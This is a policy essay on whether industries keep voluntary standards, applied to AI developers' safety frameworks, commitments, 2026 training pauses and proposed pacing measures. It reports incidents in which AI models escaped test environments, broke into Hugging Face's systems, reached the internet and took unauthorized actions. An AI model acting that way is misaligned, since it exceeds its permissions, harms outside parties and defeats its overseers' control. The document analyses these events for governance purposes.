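King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, draws a similar conclusion from research on several industries. He thinks an effective program most needs a way to punish firms that break its rules. Since antitrust law makes this hard for a trade association, successful programs rely on outside pressure from activist groups or the threat of government regulation. INPO, for instance, had the backing of the plants' insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

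A program also has to judge clearly and impartially which firms are complying, often by using a third party. Otherwise it may penalize the wrong firm, and a firm that deserves a penalty can dispute the evidence.

King's remaining feature, a forum where members can discuss and change the rules, is not among the six conditions. A forum matters most when technology changes quickly. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, met repeatedly to tighten its deadlines and later added HFCs. But a forum achieves little by itself, as Responsible Care's many meetings showed, and members can also use one to weaken the rules.

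King believed that Responsible Care had improved once it added outside audits and a system for disciplining members. He relied partly on a 2005 paper, but certification became compulsory only that year. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna later found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Audits and discipline may be necessary, but that finding suggests they also need a specific limit to enforce.

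### What famous cases leave out

Cases enter the record because something happened, such as DuPont reversing itself, a reactor melting, or Seagram buying airtime. Industries that faced the same pressures and did nothing leave historians much less to study, and the table contains only one refusal.

Studying only the cases where a standard was adopted can make a condition look more powerful than it is. Suppose 100 industries face a threat of legislation and ten respond by adopting a standard. A historian who studies only those ten will find a threat in every case and may conclude that threats work, although the threat worked in only one industry out of ten.

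Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. This suggests that a bad shared reputation is necessary for such a code, but it doesn't show how often one leads to a code. To learn that, researchers would also have to count the industries with bad reputations that never wrote a code.

Anyone who scores these conditions already knows which standards held. In 1990 an observer might have scored the distillers' agreement as having full coverage, since almost all distillers and the national networks kept to it. The lack of coverage for beer and wine looks decisive partly because the agreement later collapsed. Under the 1990 score, the distillers would be evidence against the claim that a costly standard lasts when it covers nearly everyone. A fairer test would have people score the conditions without knowing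 the outcome, or before there is one.

The table also has too few cases to separate the effects of the conditions. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only ten rows, and some involve the same companies. A single law or treaty often provides coverage, verification and sanctions together, as happened with CFCs, HFCs and cigarette commercials, so nobody can tell from those cases which of the three mattered most.

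The larger studies reduce some of these problems but share others, such as being limited to programs that exist. Van der Heijden (2013), in *Voluntary environmental governance arrangements*, criticized researchers for studying programs in isolation from their surroundings and urged them to look beyond single programs and single countries.

### Karnofsky's collection of case studies

In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards* (May 2023), Holden Karnofsky asked for studies of standards in other industries that might inform AI safety standards. With funding from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he offered at least $75 an hour, for up to 50 hours per study by default. Applicants did not have to be experts in the subject.

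Karnofsky suggested asking the same questions about each standard, including who wrote it, how costly it was to follow, how auditors avoided being fooled and what happened to a company that stopped complying. He preferred standards that covered high-stakes activities and had demanding audits, and he asked for failures as well as successes. He suggested the bond-rating system as one failure, in which outside firms misjudged how safe investments were.

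He had already written a short study of farm animal welfare, based on a conversation with the specialist Lewis Bollard. Standards that mostly formalized common industry practice had nearly universal adoption, while stricter ones from independent nonprofits had fewer participants. Bollard also pointed out that a company can be punished for falsely claiming to follow a standard even without a formal audit. A whistleblower or undercover investigator may expose the claim, which could amount to consumer or securities fraud.

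The call produced several dozen studies. *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, June 2024) links to those Karnofsky had permission to share. The list has about 40 entries, ranging from nuclear safeguards to drug testing in boxing. He had hoped to write up what he learned from the studies, but released the list without doing so.

The collection is useful for finding problems and solutions that someone designing a standard might not have thought of. It can't show how often standards succeed, because Karnofsky chose cases for their resemblance to AI and authors chose which of those to write about. He also asked each author to describe how a standard works today or worked in its heyday, so the collection can include standards that later failed, but not industries that never adopted one. Many entries concern government regulation and so provide little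 evidence about why firms would choose to limit themselves.

### Predictions for an industry that meets some of the conditions

With so few cases and so much missing evidence, the predictions below are rough, but later events could prove each of them wrong.

- If firms face a threat of law and share a bad reputation, but coverage, verification and sanctions are weak, they will adopt a code without firm numerical limits. It will last, and independent data will show members doing no better than other firms.
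- If a standard costs its members substantial sales and large competitors stay outside, it will hold only until a major member decides that it is losing too much. Once that firm leaves, the others will abandon or weaken the standard within about a year.
- If coverage, verification and sanctions are strong but restraint doesn't pay, firms will obey the letter of the rule. They will not move ahead of its deadlines, and they will shift their effort to whatever it leaves unrestricted.
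- If the threat of law fades, firms will keep the parts of a standard that cost them little and drop the parts that cost them sales, unless they have a profitable substitute.

The strongest evidence against these predictions would be an industry that kept to a costly limit for at least five years while large competitors did not adopt it and participating firms had no profitable substitute.

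## What have AI developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

AI companies limited their own sales before ChatGPT existed. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three of them announced within four days that they would stop or suspend sales of facial recognition. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed it.

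No such law had passed by May 2021, when Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would match faces. IBM replied that it still didn't sell general-purpose facial recognition or support mass surveillance. It also became unclear what Amazon's promise covered. In early 2024 FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, though the stated purpose was to find items such as weapons in images, which needn't involve matching faces.

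These promises have lasted fairly well, probably because police contracts were a tiny part of each company's business. The promises did little to keep the technology from the police, who could still buy it from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, 2023). All fifteen promised to test models internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, as summarized in Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*. The commitments were non-binding and covered only models more capable than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's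 *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. They did not require a company to hold back a model, whatever the tests showed.

The commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models. Britain's technology secretary said that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce (ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*). On paper, companies on several continents had adopted a standard that could limit their own sales.

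The companies were supposed to publish their policies before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### How a safety framework is meant to stop a company

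The companies published their policies as safety frameworks. In its framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and specifies which safeguards a model must have once tests show that it has crossed the threshold. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company is supposed to wait.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

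OpenAI first runs automated tests and may follow them with slower studies by outside experts. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can reject its advice, though a board committee oversees the decision. So the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work the month before, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

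METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for stopping development in eight. Amazon's and xAI's frameworks, for instance, had conditions for stopping deployment but not development. METR compared what the policies contain and did not assess whether companies followed them. Its count uses Anthropic's framework as it stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its promise to stop.

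### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

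In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier policy with the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the stricter industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its reason is close to the free-riding argument: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

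The new policy still promises delays, but whether they apply depends on Anthropic's competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
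| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

The last situation may be the usual one. Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have a clear lead. Showing that every competitor is careful would require strong evidence about companies that may not want to share it. Even a clear lead may be too short to finish the safety work. If Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe, its competitors will catch up after four months, and its duty to delay will end with the work unfinished.

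The delay promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but the overall pace of progress was constant. The company argues that such a trend may continue without accelerating. That may be right, but under this test AI could do much of the research without triggering any promise to delay.

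Anthropic had adjusted its rules close to a deadline before. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the main danger at that level.

The 2026 policy is stricter than the old one in some ways. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and say whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause even when none of the promises in the table applied. On December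 2, it still listed the July version as the newest (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic now promises to explain more about its decisions but leaves itself freer to go ahead.

### OpenAI's halt clause

In its first framework, introduced in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025) and would stop developing any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025, it removed the medium level, which it said had played no practical role, and allowed itself to release models at the "high" threshold once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

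OpenAI also added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require." It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match competitors. But OpenAI's minimum safeguards would then depend on those of the less careful company, and if that company cut its safeguards again, OpenAI could consider lowering its own again.

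The halt clause had its first real test in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with stronger protections against misuse (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

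Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the framework. Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop all of Astra's development on August 7 unless the company already had a standard for Critical safeguards. But by then OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and the clause let development resume once the company specified that standard. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18 it was still saying it would make that update.

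The framework seems to have had some influence, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra once it thought the model might be Critical. But OpenAI was also responding to an embarrassing failure, in which one of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI might have paused after that even without a framework.

### The accord of September 2026

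The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came less than four weeks after Astra's release. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. President Trump signed too. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reports much of the wording, each company committed itself to four layers of control:

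- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. They must also keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
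- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The accord sets no deadline for companies to hire an auditor or form a committee, and no penalty for failing to do so. The auditor's report goes to the board, and the company does not have to publish it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards but set no deadline for writing them. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

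The accord also sets no limit on what a company may build. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what they are intended to do. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had the same weakness after 2005, when auditors certified members' management systems but emissions fell no faster. An AI company could pass every audit under the accord and still release a model that it would have held back under its own 2023 framework.

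Signing the accord required little change from the companies because several of the practices were already in place, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer. Basu reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility."

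### What researchers found when they checked

The most detailed check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 got zero.

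A zero here doesn't prove that a company had poor security, because the study could score only what companies made public. Some may have protected their weights well and said nothing, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also earn points for describing a practice it followed badly. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders could verify the promises than of whether companies kept them. They are discouraging about verification, because the companies made these promises to the White House to earn public trust.

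*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap to a full score by copying one another. The rest of the gap may partly reflect a demanding standard, because AI developers lack the decades of accident data that aviation and nuclear engineers can use.

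The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favors slowing AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' wider safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep much more capable AI under control. The institute's views may have influenced which questions the panel answered, but Stelling and her colleagues also gave low grades using a different method.

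All three studies came out before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's first Critical model, and none could test whether a company would halt when its framework required it to. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

Companies sometimes report keeping a specific promise. Anthropic runs a bug bounty program that pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It set a goal of finding these weaknesses itself at least as well as all the outsiders in the program. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026, before its January 2027 deadline, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal had a date and a measurable result, which makes it easier to check than most of the promises above, although Anthropic graded itself. Meeting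 the goal also didn't require the company to sell less.

### Promises that became law

California and New York have turned some of these promises into legal duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the laws that passed were modest and resembled what companies already did. Stricter proposals failed. In 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave that requirement out.

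California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents.

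The promise of outside testing fared worse. California's legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's bill began with a similar requirement but lost it after fierce opposition. Both laws now leave outside evaluation optional. Illinois has since approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires it. The companies that signed the 2026 accord voluntarily promised outside evaluation, which two of the most important state laws had not required.

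The European Union comes closest to making the Seoul promise enforceable. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define measurable levels of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Companies still choose much of what counts as acceptable risk.

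Companies can also keep their legal duties separate from their broader promises. Anthropic says it meets requirements such as California's through separate documents because its scaling policy isn't meant to cover every obligation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for the California and EU rules. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI (2026)). If regulators enforce only the documents written for them, a company could weaken its other documents without breaking the law.

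### Which promises cost a developer sales?

Companies lost some police contracts because of their facial recognition promises. Most of the written promises since then have cost money for testing, security and staff, but it is hard to find a sale that a company lost because of them. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause before the conflict it feared had arisen. OpenAI dropped its medium-risk limit in April 2025, three months before it first treated a model as High. The old limit might not have blocked that model, because it applied to the risk left after safeguards.

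Astra is the best candidate for an exception. OpenAI says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A two-week training pause may also have postponed some revenue, though OpenAI has not said how much. The Hugging Face incident would probably have forced some of the spending anyway.

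Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay its next model was potentially more expensive, but none of its policy's promises about delays clearly required it.

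## What did AI developers do to slow themselves down in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted the training of unreleased models after their AI agents did things nobody had authorized. In September, the leaders of four developers publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model, though it said no incident had forced the delay.

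### The employees' statement and the summer pauses

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" has become the industry's word for slowing progress without stopping it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make slowing down possible, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reasoning was close to the free-riding argument. They said each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to hold back alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone at once.

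The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, but their signatures did not commit their companies to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. A later copy lists 1,386 names.

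OpenAI paused part of its training in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and moved resources to safety work (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

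Anthropic's summer pause also extended to product development. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

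By early September, OpenAI's leaders were talking about slowing the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported that its AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Sam Altman then told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. But OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. It might have slowed some of its work anyway, so it is harder to tell how much it would be giving up for safety.

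### September 12: Amodei's essay and three endorsements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

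Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that current models are good enough to study, so researchers could use the extra time.

The endorsements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. His support was surprising because he hadn't joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but wrote that "the details need working through."

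None of the three set a limit on his own company's models that day. But Altman promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI, matching the one step Amodei had committed Anthropic to take alone (Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). That night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily instead of waiting for the government.

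### What Anthropic did, and what it wants the law to require

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, was partly a response to that kind of challenge. In it, he described several steps that Anthropic was taking alone and separately proposed a law for all frontier developers. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, lists both and notes that Amodei called Anthropic's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

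| Subject | What Anthropic is doing | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new model to improve later ones | Waiting 14 days | Waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to lengthen the wait |
| Training | Delaying one model's pretraining by at least six weeks | No training past certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security |
| Release | Holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse | Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a release |
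| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Employee-like access at every frontier developer |

During the 14-day wait, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei's reason is that the wait gives researchers more time to study a new model before it contributes to the next one.

The waiting period is meant to draw a line within what Amodei sees as a wide range of uses of AI in AI research. AI has helped companies filter data and speed up calculations for years, which he considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involved, which he thinks no company should allow. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would forbid too much, while a waiting period only delays the use of each new model.

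Anthropic is also moving staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of the senior people in charge of making models more capable. These employees come from the teams that train models and run them efficiently, so the transfers may slow Anthropic's progress for longer than the training delay does, though Anthropic could move them back.

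ABC News reports that the pretraining delay could last beyond January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. Meanwhile, the company is setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, cleaning its training data, and replacing outside software with its own.

Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei wrote in a footnote would let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was about to spend its computing power on their later training anyway. Another replied that if so, an employee would probably expose it. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish its training schedule.

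### OpenAI's second pause and its principles

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models on September 20, after a model broke out of its test environment and reached the internet. According to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report in The Verge, it also stopped evaluating those models and letting them use tools. As in August, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei describes Anthropic's November delay as a precaution.

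OpenAI published its own principles in *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and company president Greg Brockman argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." The limits would rise as people became more capable and as confidence in safety grew. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit.

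The first check proposed in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check. It also argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and described its own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. Its principles are therefore mainly a proposal for rules that would bind everyone, while Anthropic's November steps took effect without anyone else's agreement.

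### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have also publicly supported the idea of slowing down. In September, all three signed the White House Accord, which doesn't limit any company's models. Senior scientists at Google and Meta signed the employees' statement in July, and Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Meta doesn't appear in Berkowitz's account of that day's endorsements.

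When Anthropic revealed its summer pause, Nolan described the company as only the second leading developer to disclose one, after OpenAI. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had therefore disclosed no comparable pause by September 2, though any of them may have slowed down without announcing it.

### Development was speeding up

While these companies were talking about slowing down, evidence grew that AI development was accelerating. Anthropic invited the nonprofit METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought much of the increase came from the help of AI.

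Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But it also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

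Models already on the market were improving quickly too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter most for AI research, and says they are getting harder to measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and it set a record on an index that combines many tests (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Anthropic's announcement that it would hold back new frontier models came three weeks after it released its strongest one.

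### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure progress

A company that promises to slow down needs a way to show that it has. In November OpenAI published a measure that developers usually keep secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, such as a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before:

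loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next)

Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, and its loss is about 1.39. If the probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2 and loss to about 0.69. A lower value of either means better predictions.

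OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. But the faster trend covers less than a year, and a model trained on more code could do better on this test without improving as much at other things.

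Pachocki suggested that developers adopt the same limits, based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' curves fall but not the loss values themselves.

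Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers and actions. OpenAI's older models illustrate the problem.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

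GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Under a limit on loss alone, a developer might have had to hold back GPT-4.5 while being free to release the more capable o3.

A company could also change its loss figure by adjusting its training data or the test format. A limit on loss would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

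Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75%. If the same holds for the leading closed models, a strict cap on perplexity would cut the pace of progress by only about half. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since a cap would push companies to look for improvements elsewhere.

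Anthropic prefers to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It had already proposed some measures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These include how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. They could show that a company was automating its research even if its loss barely changed. But they would be harder to turn into a single limit, because companies would have to agree on what counts as AI doing the work.

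In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the companies closely, calls OpenAI's measure a good candidate for one measure among several. He also credits OpenAI with publishing it even though doing so put the company at a real disadvantage.

### When should developers slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on pacing but would slow development at different points. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could go as fast as it liked until its models reached a shared limit, then would have to stop until it could monitor them well enough. Amodei proposes a waiting period after every significant advance, even if the new model is far below any danger level. He wants limits tied to ability in addition to the wait.

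If developers set the first limit too high, they will reach it only after their models have become dangerous, but if they set it too low, the careful companies will stop early and others will have more reason to stay out. As of December 8, the two companies still disagreed about both the unit of measurement and the point at which to slow down, according to AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026).

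### What does a six-week delay cost?

Amodei's statement that American developers are rarely more than "a few months apart" allows a rough estimate, which depends on the size of Anthropic's lead and how much time its smaller-scale research recovers. The table compares recovering none of the six weeks with recovering two, and assumes that rivals don't slow down.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Share lost if Anthropic recovers nothing | Share lost if it recovers two weeks |
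|---|---|---|
| Two months | 69% | 46% |
| Three months | 46% | 31% |
| Four months | 35% | 23% |

Anthropic's actual lead may be smaller than any of these, given how quickly GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Fable 5.2. If the two companies are level, a six-week delay could put Anthropic behind for about that long. Some customers would switch to the better model, and some might not come back. But companies that have built their software around Claude may not think a few weeks' difference is worth the trouble of switching.

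The delay looks much smaller given METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Suppose Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its earlier progress every year. It has delayed only one part of its work, but even if it stopped all development for six weeks and never made up the lost time, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress that year.

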